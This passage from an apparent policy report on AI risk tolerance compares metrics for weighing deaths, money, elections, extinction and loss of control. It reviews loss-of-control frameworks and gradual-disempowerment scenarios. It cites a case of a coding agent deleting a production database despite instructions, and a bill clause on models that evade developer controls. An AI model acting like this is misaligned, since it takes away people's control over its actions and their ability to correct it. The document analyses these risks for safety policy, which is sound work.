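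Even with separate limits, a regulator implicitly sets exchange rates between harms when it decides how strict each limit should be. Suppose a developer has $1 million left to spend on safeguards, which could prevent either 0.05 expected deaths or $2 million in expected losses. If a tighter limit on losses forces it to prevent the losses, the regulator has in effect valued a death at less than $40 million. If the same money could prevent 0.5 expected deaths at another developer, the same limit would imply a value of less than $4 million. The regulator may never have intended either figure, and may not know enough about the developers' costs to calculate them. But a regulator that learned of the second case and kept the limit unchanged would find it hard to deny having traded deaths against losses.

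Even then, the figure describes the effects of the decision rather than what anyone believes a life is worth. A regulator who has to choose between incomparable options hasn't shown that one is better, just as a person who chooses law over the clarinet hasn't shown that law is the better career. Implied rates are still useful for finding mistakes. A regulator can set separate limits, calculate the rates they imply for a few realistic releases, and change any limit that produces an absurd rate.

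A regulator can also combine separate limits with a total. Versions A and C fail the limits, and C and D fail the every-weights rule. A regulator who required both tests would accept only B, which stays within every limit and has a total below 1 even at the most cautious exchange rates.

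## Loss of human control and extinction on each scale

Extinction is permanent, and losing control of AI could be too, whereas a country that loses free elections may win them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent outcomes. In extinction, everyone dies. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never restore a viable civilization. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-term future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may stay alive and even prosper.

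The table applies several metrics to a disaster that kills 99% of people, to extinction, and to disempowerment without deaths. It assumes a population of 8 billion with an average of 40 years left to live, and values each death at $14.2 million. The third row also assumes that humanity would otherwise keep its present size for a million years, and that the survivors of the 99% disaster would need 1,000 years to recover.

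| Metric | 99% of people die | Everyone dies | Disempowerment, no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 7.92 billion | 8 billion | 0 |
| Life-years of people alive today | 317 billion | 320 billion | 0 |
| Life-years, including future people | Up to 8 trillion | 8,000 trillion | 0 |
| Money, counting only deaths | $112,000 trillion | $114,000 trillion | 0 |
| Delphi severity class | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic, if it counts as authoritarian lock-in |

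### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion, but only the first war would leave survivors who could continue civilization.

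Counting deaths supports the majority view, since the last 1% of people adds only 1% to the total. So does counting the life-years of people alive today. If future people count, extinction is at least 1,000 times as bad as the 99% disaster in the table, and 25,000 times as bad as it would be if they didn't count. The 25,000-fold difference is more than ten times the ratio of the highest to the lowest price that AI severity thresholds imply for a death.

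Some philosophers reject Parfit's conclusion because people who never exist can't miss anything. They think extinction is bad mainly for those who die. Others accept that future lives matter but doubt that the future would be long or good.

Discounting removes most of the disagreement. At 3% a year, the 40 years an average person has left count as 23, and an endless future at today's population counts as 33 years per person, so future people add less than half to the total. But at that rate a death in 500 years counts for less than a millionth of a death today, which few people would defend.

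A count of deaths can even miss human extinction. If a pathogen made everyone infertile but was otherwise harmless, nobody would die early, but humanity would be extinct within about a century.

### Jones's model of safety spending

At $14.2 million per death, extinction costs about 1,000 years of the world's economic output, which nobody could pay. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) instead asks how much income people should give up to make extinction less likely. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, is now on leave at Anthropic, but he wrote the paper before the move, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics.

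In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and AI safety for ten years. At the end of that period, AI either kills everyone or the danger is over. More safety spending makes extinction less likely, with diminishing returns. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, so a $10 million life and consumption of $56,000 a year give about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, Jones gets a quick estimate:

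0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model lets effectiveness and risk change with spending. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction if nobody spends anything. Money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Over ten years this gives

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At that level, effectiveness is 0.275 and the value of life is about 103 years of consumption, so the right-hand side of the main formula is about 0.19. The value of life is lower than 180 because people have fewer years left when the danger arrives, because the model discounts the future, and because people who have given up income value each remaining dollar more.

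For comparison, Jones estimates that Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity during COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in 33% of the runs, where the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it. With the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending. There is no good evidence on how much risk a given sum would remove. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reported that Jones says he can't give the exact right number.

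The baseline leaves out future generations, so it counts a 1% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a random 1% of people. It therefore gives no weight to the difference that mattered most to Parfit. Counting one additional generation, as large as today's population, raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%.

That omission makes the argument easier to accept. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that a prominent argument based on the interests of future people would require reducing the risk of existential catastrophe even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments can't use that argument to guide policy, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

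A monetary metric also has to compare extinction with what AI might add to people's lives. Platypus Economics gives the example of AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer if they survived, but the chance that a catastrophe would have occurred is about one in three. The gamble can be worth taking if every 10% rise in income adds the same amount of wellbeing, but it looks very bad if wellbeing has a ceiling that rich people have nearly reached.

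### When one guess decides the total

Severity classes avoid such enormous numbers by setting no upper limit on the top class. On the Delphi rubric, a safeguard that reduced a pandemic's death toll from everyone to a million people would save nearly 8 billion lives without changing the rating.

Adding extinction to a total has the opposite drawback. Take the invented release with 0.2 expected deaths a year and a limit of 0.5, and suppose someone estimates a 1 in 100 million chance that it leads to extinction that year. That adds

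0.00000001 × 8 billion = 80

expected deaths, 400 times as many as everything else. If the chance is really 1 in 10 billion, it adds 0.8, and the release still fails. To pass, the chance must be below about 1 in 27 billion. Experts couldn't agree within a factor of two on the failure rate of a rocket with 227 launches, so nobody could show that a model meets that standard.

Counting future people makes the problem much worse. If the population stayed at today's size for a million years and people lived for 80 years each, 100 trillion people would live in that time. The same 1 in 100 million chance would then count as a million expected deaths.

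This is not a reason to ignore extinction. If the estimate of 1 in 100 million is right, 80 expected deaths are far worse than 0.2. Many experts also give much higher probabilities for AI as a whole. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. These probabilities are not tiny, but they are still poorly known. A single model's contribution to the overall risk is the hardest to estimate, and doing so may be impossible.

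One response is to cap the scale. If every disaster counts as at most 1 million deaths, the possibility of extinction adds 0.01 expected deaths, and the release passes with a total of 0.21 expected deaths. With a cap of 100 million, it adds 1, and the release fails. The choice of cap therefore decides the result, and any cap counts all disasters above it as equally bad.

A more elaborate formula can't remove the dilemma. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory of choice under risk must do at least one of three unattractive things: let tiny chances of enormous outcomes outweigh any certain benefit, permit people to pass up enormous possible gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

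A separate limit for extinction keeps a guess about its probability from overwhelming the rest of the total. If that limit is 1 in 10 million a year, the release passes both tests, and the developer still has a reason to reduce the 0.2 expected deaths from other causes. But a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction equals 800 expected deaths, 1,600 times what the ordinary limit allows. A regulator could defend this larger allowance by saying that no developer could demonstrate a lower probability, but that defense is about the limits of the evidence rather than how bad extinction would be.

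Regulators can also limit the probability of an event without estimating how much harm would follow. This approach suits loss of control, whose possible outcomes vary so much that Caputo and colleagues consider its severity difficult to estimate. The approach works only if everyone agrees on what counts as losing control.

### Degrees of losing control

Definitions of loss of control don't agree yet. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding system that deleted a company's production database despite instructions not to change anything. On a broad reading, the EU wording covers this incident, though Stix and colleagues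 doubt that its drafters intended that. The International AI Safety Report's definition clearly excludes it.

Stix and her co-authors, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, propose three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation:** The AI causes limited harm, and people can easily stop it. They don't count this as true loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control:** The AI causes great harm, and stopping it is difficult and expensive but possible.
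- **Strict loss of control:** The harm is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They then rated each scenario's severity and persistence from 0 to 100, using the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

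Bounded loss of control begins at $1.4 billion, which scores 62. The dollar figure comes from an American national risk assessment and is adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in the bounded class, and the other four end in extinction.

Stix and colleagues use the same damage estimate for both ratings, so the second adds no information to the first. They argue that harm which is harder to interrupt usually lasts longer and costs more. But a disaster that did $10 trillion of damage in an hour and then stopped would still score high on persistence.

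Persistence also differs from reversibility. Stix and colleagues compare the difference to that between stopping a row of falling dominoes and standing them up again. If an AI system erased the only copy of a country's land records in one second, there would be nothing left to interrupt, but the loss might be permanent.

Their top value, $550 trillion, is about $69,000 per person alive, or 39 million deaths at $14.2 million per death. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the best measure and suggest that later work could use health or wellbeing.

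Other researchers grade the warning signs of a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five warning levels, starting with normal operation and no observed indicators. A government could use such levels to decide when to prepare, but they don't measure harm. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

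All these approaches leave open whether losing control is bad if nothing else happens. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) holds that it is a psychological harm regardless of other consequences. That would give it a value above zero, but psychological harm depends on people noticing, and they may not notice if they lose control gradually.

### Disempowerment without deaths

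*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, organizations that keep humans in charge fall behind their competitors. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence governments, which makes it harder for people to protect themselves through politics.

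Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may stay rich while their influence shrinks. GDP grows, crime falls and elections continue, but AI systems make most of the important decisions. In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

Absolute disempowerment would eventually show up in deaths, DALYs and lost income. Relative disempowerment adds no deaths or DALYs, and it would look like a success when measured by GDP. WELLBYs would not capture it either if people were content. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their scale because it is too uncertain.

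If losing influence over the future is about as bad as losing free elections, it can be given a rough price. In the invented country of 50 million people, a year without elections cost between $216 billion and $1,360 billion. For 8 billion people with the same average income, that is $35 trillion to $218 trillion a year. If the loss is permanent and the discount rate is 3%, the total is about $1,150 trillion to $7,250 trillion, or 1% to 6% of the price of extinction. The comparison is crude because the survey respondents weren't asked about a permanent loss.

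Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence more directly by tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the complexity of laws, which may become too hard for people to understand. These figures could show a trend, but nobody knows at what level people could no longer recover their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points as an open research question.

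*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) comes closer to a single unit. It defines a person's power as their ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, then combines power across people and over time. The method would register a loss of power even if everyone stayed healthy, but a developer would still need to decide how much lost power is equivalent to a death.

So far there is more evidence about individuals than about humanity as a whole. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found some in which the assistant wrote complete scripts for personal decisions and users appeared to follow them word for word. This may harm those users, but it doesn't show that people are losing control of governments or economies.

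*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If that assumption is wrong, the probability of disempowerment should be lower, but permanent disempowerment would be just as bad.

### Measuring speed instead of harm

For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues set a threshold without estimating harm. Such automation could make loss of control more likely, but it has no precedent, and they consider it infeasible for now to model how it would cause harm. They propose a threshold of AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

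One index measures progress by combining many capability tests. On Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before it released Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16 but still below the threshold.

Outsiders can check this calculation without estimating the probability of extinction. However, the threshold lags because it measures progress made before the newest model could help with research. It also doesn't convert to deaths or dollars, so a regulator can't tell whether fivefold progress is more or less tolerable than a given risk from cyberattacks.

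### Time horizon, reversibility and who counts

Any figure for extinction or loss of control needs a time horizon. If people irreversibly lose control six months after a release and the first deaths come ten years later, a criterion that covers only the first year records no harm. Stix and colleagues warn that the moment of losing control may be hard to identify, especially in advance. A developer could partly address this problem by counting harm when it becomes unavoidable instead of when it occurs.

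The horizon also determines how much reversibility matters. Over a 20-year horizon, a dictatorship that falls after two decades looks as bad as one that never ends. A criterion that covers a longer period needs a definition of recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki require only that survivors keep or restore enough capacity for a viable human future, even if they don't rebuild today's institutions or technology. Someone who considers democracy essential would set a higher standard and class more disasters as permanent.

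The developer must also state whether the figure counts future people, and at what discount rate. These choices can change the harm of extinction by a factor of 25,000, so the developer should report the total for people alive today separately from any total that includes later generations.

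## Do people hold stable exchange rates, and whose should count?

Analysts mostly get exchange rates between harms by asking people or observing their choices. The value of a statistical life, disability weights and the price of free elections all come from such evidence. If small changes to a question change the answers a lot, a total harm estimate based on those answers reflects how the question was asked as much as what people care about.

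### A hundred times as many birds

The best-known evidence of this problem comes from a dispute over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. After the tanker ran aground off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected officials to price the damage by surveying the public, and it hired economists to examine whether such surveys work. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that kill migrating waterfowl. Each shopper read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

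| Birds saved | Respondents | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The first group's price per bird is about 90 times the third group's. Small samples don't explain this gap. The third group's mean is $8 higher than the first's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$21 to $37 based on the spread of the answers. Even at the top of that range, people would pay less than 50% more for a hundred times as many birds.

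Exxon stood to gain from the result, although Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that the company did not pressure them over their choice of topics. The team also left out 29% of the responses, mostly because people gave no number or objected to paying. Critics add that the questionnaire described the deaths as shares of all the birds in the region, from much less than 1% to about 2%, so someone who focused on the shares would have seen all three problems as small.

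In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, the economist Richard Carson counts over 30 tests that compared separate groups. He accepts that surveys can produce results like the one for birds but denies that they generally do. Some of the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999), researchers asked people what they would pay to protect several endangered species or only some of them. Separate groups would pay significantly more for the larger set, but people who valued both sets would not. One would expect the opposite, since people who see both sets can easily make their answers consistent.

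A survey can pass these tests and still be a poor source of exchange rates, because the tests only check whether people would pay more to remove a larger risk. An analyst who multiplies a price per death by a number of deaths assumes that the payment rises in proportion to the risk. Suppose people would pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death but only $284 to remove a risk ten times as large. The survey would pass, but the first answer implies a value of $14.2 million per statistical life and the second implies $2.84 million.

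### The same lives in a larger crowd

The number of human victims causes a similar problem. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) describes how people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person become indifferent when that person is "one of many".

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* by holding the number of lives saved constant and varying the number at risk. According to the Australian Psychological Society's summary of one comparison, people were more willing to send aid that would save 1,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 (14%) than 1,500 in a camp of 250,000 (0.6%).

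In another study, they asked respondents how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding, which Slovic gives as $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 lives for one that threatened 290,000. The implied price of a life fell from about $1,100 to $100. Respondents probably wanted a treatment that helped a decent share of the patients and were not thinking about a price per life.

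Concern can even shrink as the number of victims grows, according to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*. In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across. His model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in Britain, which is unused to mass deaths, than in a country that has seen many. If he is right, a survey taken after a year with many deadly disasters could produce different weights from one taken after a year with few.

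Few people would argue that a refugee's life matters less because the camp is larger, so numbing looks more like a mistake than a value regulators should respect. A good method would help people notice it.

### Refusing the trade

Some people won't give an exchange rate. In a 2000 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. Other participants read that he had to choose between two sick boys.

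Participants condemned the administrator for putting the hospital's other needs first. They also thought less of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for deliberating longer. Tetlock calls the first choice a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against money, and the second a tragic trade-off.

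This is awkward for a developer or regulator who publishes an exchange rate, because thinking carefully about the rate may itself offend people. But Tetlock later reported that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. The hospital's equipment, for example, would presumably save patients too, so the administrator was partly choosing between lives.

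How a survey treats refusals also affects its averages. As is normal practice, Desvousges and colleagues removed 95 people who offered nothing as a protest, so the remaining answers show what birds are worth only to people who accept the question. A survey on elections that did the same would leave out people who think elections shouldn't have a price.

### Six hours with the evidence

Shoppers answering a questionnaire have little time to learn about a problem or notice that their answers conflict. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Keith Florig and Granger Morgan, developed a slower procedure for ranking risks, called the deliberative method.

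In autumn 2012, researchers used it to compare ten threats to the United States, including hurricanes, pandemic flu, a terrorist nuclear bomb and cyberattacks on infrastructure. They paid 26 members of the public $100 each to attend one of three workshops, which lasted five to six hours. A four-page sheet described each threat by 17 attributes, such as average yearly deaths, the greatest economic damage from one event, displaced households and disruption of government services.

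Participants first ranked the hazards by their own judgement. They then ranked the attributes by importance, from which the researchers calculated a second ranking of the hazards. Each participant considered why the two rankings differed and revised their own. The group next discussed the hazards and agreed on a joint ranking. Everyone then gave a final individual ranking and could dissent from the joint one.

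The table shows how closely participants agreed before and after, in these workshops and two earlier studies. The figures are average correlations between pairs of participants, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no tendency to agree.

| Participants | First ranking | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland security, workshop 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Homeland security, workshop 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
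| Homeland security, workshop 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Risk managers | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Lay people, environmental and safety hazards | 0.39 | 0.87 |

The fourth row comes from *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001), in which 218 risk managers ranked dangers to students at a fictitious school. The last row comes from *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004), in which 23 lay people ranked ten hazards in a fictitious county. Agreement rose in every row, though the rise in workshop 2 could easily be due to chance.

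The homeland security participants cared most about deaths and serious injuries, but all of them reported using at least 10 of the 17 attributes. The groups reached similar rankings, except for the nuclear bomb, which they placed third, first and sixth. Their discussions suggest that they disagreed mainly about how likely such an attack was, so the gap doesn't show that they weighed the harm differently.

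Some of the agreement may be conformity. The group's ranking influenced people's final rankings nearly twice as much as their own first rankings did, but participants gave the workshops 5.2 out of 6 for encouraging different opinions. The sample was also very small, and most participants came through online advertisements.

The US Department of Homeland Security later used an approach presented in *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* to compare cross-border threats as different as terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. Deliberation may be especially useful when data are scarce, as they are for most AI harms. *Involving the Public* (2004) reports that surveys and interviews about environmental problems in Washington, DC, worked less well where technical information was lacking, and suggests that deliberation might bring more agreement.

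### The same order from different weights

These studies are good evidence that people can compare unlike harms sensibly, but weaker evidence that they hold stable exchange rates, because people can agree on a ranking for different reasons. Morgan and colleagues found similar rankings even among people who disagreed about which attributes mattered most.

For example, one panel member might think a death is as bad as losing $1 million, while another might put the figure at $50 million.

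| Event | Deaths | Financial loss | Total at $1 million per death | Total at $50 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 500 | $10 billion | $10.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Earthquake | 100 | $3 billion | $3.1 billion | $8 billion |
| Chemical leak | 10 | $0.5 billion | $0.51 billion | $1 billion |
| Cyberattack | 0 | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The two members would rank the first three events in the same order at any exchange rate, because the events with more deaths also cost more. They disagree only about the cyberattack, which the first member ranks as worse than the earthquake and the second ranks as less bad. The order changes at an exchange rate of $20 million per death.

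Many AI harms resemble the cyberattack. Fraud mostly costs money, while surveillance and election interference may kill nobody and cost little. Rankings of floods and earthquakes are therefore weak evidence of whether people would agree about AI harms, and so is the agreement between countries on disability weights. A panel meant to supply exchange rates has to answer direct questions about amounts, like the comparisons of deaths and blackouts in Keeney and Raiffa's method.

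### Fifty people and "some bad things"

No survey or choice experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public how much of one AI harm it would accept to avoid another. The choice experiments on democracy come closest, but they don't mention AI. Two controversies from October 2026 at least show what commentators object to when someone in the industry states a tolerance for harm.

In a Politico interview published on 4 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI and for people's agency. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI*, he said he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee against major hacks, misuse and fraud, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. He also said he did not accept truly catastrophic risks, including a serious loss of control.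 UNIAN also reported that he called such risks unacceptable, but Tom's Guide took him to mean that he doesn't believe in them, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*.

On the first reading, Altman was describing a familiar kind of criterion, which sets a separate limit for catastrophes and allows trade-offs below it. He gave no amounts for either part. Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reports that the pollster Adam Carlson complained that Altman hadn't specified what he meant. The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether the "bad things" included tens of millions of lost jobs, a mass surveillance state or mass extinction. Altman had apparently ruled out mass extinction, but his remark leaves the other two open.

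Other critics cared less about the amounts. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Altman shouldn't decide which bad things humanity has to accept, and the technology company Proton joked that Altman was happy to accept them "as long as they happen to you". Cybernews quotes both in *Planes crashing, Teslas killing pedestrians*.

The second controversy was over a draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies".

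An opinion piece in Zeteo took the threshold to mean that Anthropic thinks a model "should be permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people". That goes beyond the reported text, which sets a condition for government intervention and doesn't declare smaller harms acceptable. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes the narrower objection that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would also be the only federal agency able to seek a suspension, and AI-powered fraud would not count, however much it cost. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill.

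The thresholds match those in California's SB 53 and imply the same $20 million per person, but these critics attacked the size of the thresholds, not the rate between them. Zeteo's sarcasm about Anthropic's "scrupulous moral accounting" is what one would expect from Tetlock's experiments. But a few commentators are not a sample of the public, and most Americans may have no opinion about either figure.

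### Who should set the weights

Developers have a practical claim to set the weights because they choose between safeguards long before a regulator sees a model, and they need some way to compare the harms those safeguards prevent. But they also save money whenever they give a harm less weight. The News International points out in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. Developers' weights can be used until someone else sets them, provided the developers publish them.

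Experts are better placed than lay people to say how many patients die in a blackout or how long a ransomware attack lasts, but this doesn't tell them how large a financial loss is as bad as a death. The scientists who advise the US Environmental Protection Agency said in 1990 that science could not and should not completely replace subjective judgement in ranking risks. Resources' *Comparative Risk and the States* reports that they recommended involving lay people because comparing different health effects is so subjective.

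A regulator can impose the same weights on every company, so none gains by choosing lenient ones. It also answers to courts and elected politicians. Participants in a forum held by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted that private firms can choose which risks to insure, while public bodies must accommodate the public's beliefs about risk. But companies lobby the politicians who write a regulator's mandate. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

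Citizens' panels have no commercial interest in the result and, unlike survey respondents, have time to change their minds. But whoever writes the information sheets can steer them, and panels tend to produce a single ranking that makes their members look more unanimous than they were. Granger Morgan and his co-investigators argue in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (2000) that decision makers need both the result and a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed.

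The people exposed to a harm have the strongest moral claim to set its weight, because they suffer if it is too low. But a widely used model exposes nearly everyone to some harm. Hospital patients might want a high weight on outages and shopkeepers a high weight on fraud, and someone still has to decide between them. Giving each group a veto would block almost any release.

A regulator should set the binding weights, because voters can remove the politicians responsible if the weights are bad. Panels should supply the range of exchange rates, and the regulator should have to explain any choice outside it. Exposed groups need a cap on their own risk more than they need control over the exchange rate, since even a favorable rate doesn't guarantee that the harm won't fall on them.

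### A study that could settle the empirical part

A large experiment could show whether panels' exchange rates are stable enough to use in risk tolerance criteria. Researchers would recruit representative samples in several countries and randomly assign people to an ordinary survey or a two-day panel. Separate teams would write the information sheets for different panels, so that any steering by the sheets would make the panels' exchange rates differ.

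Some panels would compare deaths with money, others elections with deaths, and others elections with money. If a death is as bad as losing $10 million, and a year without free elections is as bad as 20,000 deaths, that year should also be as bad as losing $200 billion. Different panels would consider 100, 1,000 or 10,000 deaths, to test whether people give each death less weight as the number grows. The researchers would repeat the questions six months later, and would also ask developers, risk managers and highly exposed people, such as hospital patients.

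If exchange rates from independent panels differed by no more than a factor of about three, the choice of panel would matter less than the usual errors in estimating AI risk, and a regulator could reasonably use one rate. If the rates differed by a factor of 100, an average would represent almost nobody's views.

The researchers should also count refusals instead of discarding them. When people refuse to trade deaths or elections for money, the researchers could explain what the money would otherwise buy, such as hospital care that saves lives, and ask again. People who then agree were probably objecting to the description, while those who still refuse probably want a separate limit for that harm, so recording their answer as a very high price would misrepresent them.

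## Does the choice of metric change which risks are intolerable?

Disagreement about exchange rates matters only if it changes decisions. If every metric condemned the same risks, a regulator could pick any of them. Four invented scenarios test this, each with a yearly probability:

- A: a cyberattack on power and hospitals, with a 1% chance. It kills 200 people, seriously injures 3,000 and costs $20 billion.
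- B: an attack with an engineered pathogen, with a 0.01% chance. It kills 500,000 people and costs $1 trillion.
- C: an influence campaign that leaves a national election without an accepted result, with a 2% chance. Riots kill 20 people, and the economic loss is $5 billion.
- D: a lasting loss of control over public institutions, with a 0.01% chance. Nobody dies.

### Six tests of the same scenarios

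A serious injury counts as 0.1 deaths, and preventing a death is worth $13 million. For A, the expected harm in money is

0.01 × ($20 billion + 200 × $13 million + 3,000 × $1.3 million) = $265 million a year

If we used the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, A would come to $271 million and B to $810 million instead of $750 million, which makes no important difference.

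In the life-year calculation, the hospital patients in A lose 15 years each, and everyone who dies in B or C loses 40. Each serious injury counts as one lost healthy year.

The limits are also invented. The regulator allows 3 expected deaths a year, or 120 life-years at 40 years per death. The limit in money is $200 million, well above the $39 million value of 3 deaths, because it covers financial losses as well as deaths. Under the worst-category rule, a "severe" event may have a yearly probability of up to 1 in 1,000, and a "catastrophic" event up to 1 in 100,000. The separate limits are 3 expected deaths, 50 expected serious injuries, $250 million of expected losses, a 1 in 100 chance of a failed national election and a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting loss of control over institutions.

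| Test | Limit per year | A: cyberattack | B: pathogen | C: failed election | D: lost institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 3 | 2 | 50 (fails) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted deaths | 3 | 5 (fails) | 50 (fails) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Life-years | 120 | 60 | 2,000 (fails) | 16 | 0 |
| Money, before institutional damage | $200 million | $265 million (fails) | $750 million (fails) | $105 million | $0 |
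| Worst-category rule | Depends on class | Severe (fails) | Catastrophic (fails) | Severe (fails) | Catastrophic (fails) |
| Separate limits | One per harm | Passes | Fails on deaths | Fails on elections | Fails on control |

Scenario B is intolerable on every test, and no scenario is tolerable on all of them. Scenarios C and D are tolerable on every test that counts only deaths or financial losses, but intolerable on the two tests that include the kinds of harm they cause.

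Some of the variation comes from the limits rather than the metrics. A fails on weighted deaths partly because the regulator added injuries to the total but left the limit at 3. If injuries usually account for half of all harm, as Germany and IACS assumed for shipping, the limit should have doubled to 6, and A would pass.

The severity classes come from the Delphi rubric, which MIT FutureTech published in full, and they depend on some odd details. B is catastrophic because of its $1 trillion loss. Its half a million deaths alone would only make it "severe", because the rubric's top class starts at one million deaths. A's $20 billion loss falls into the gap between the two highest financial classes, but its 200 deaths make it severe. C is severe because of its $5 billion loss. Its political damage might count only as "undermining of democratic institutions", which is one class lower. D reaches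 the top class if the assessor treats it as authoritarian lock-in.

### How far a weight has to move

A break-even weight is the value at which two options change places. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks retired American coal sites, includes a general formula for it. In simplified form,

change needed in a weight (%) = 100 × gap between the totals ÷ (gap on that criterion × current weight)

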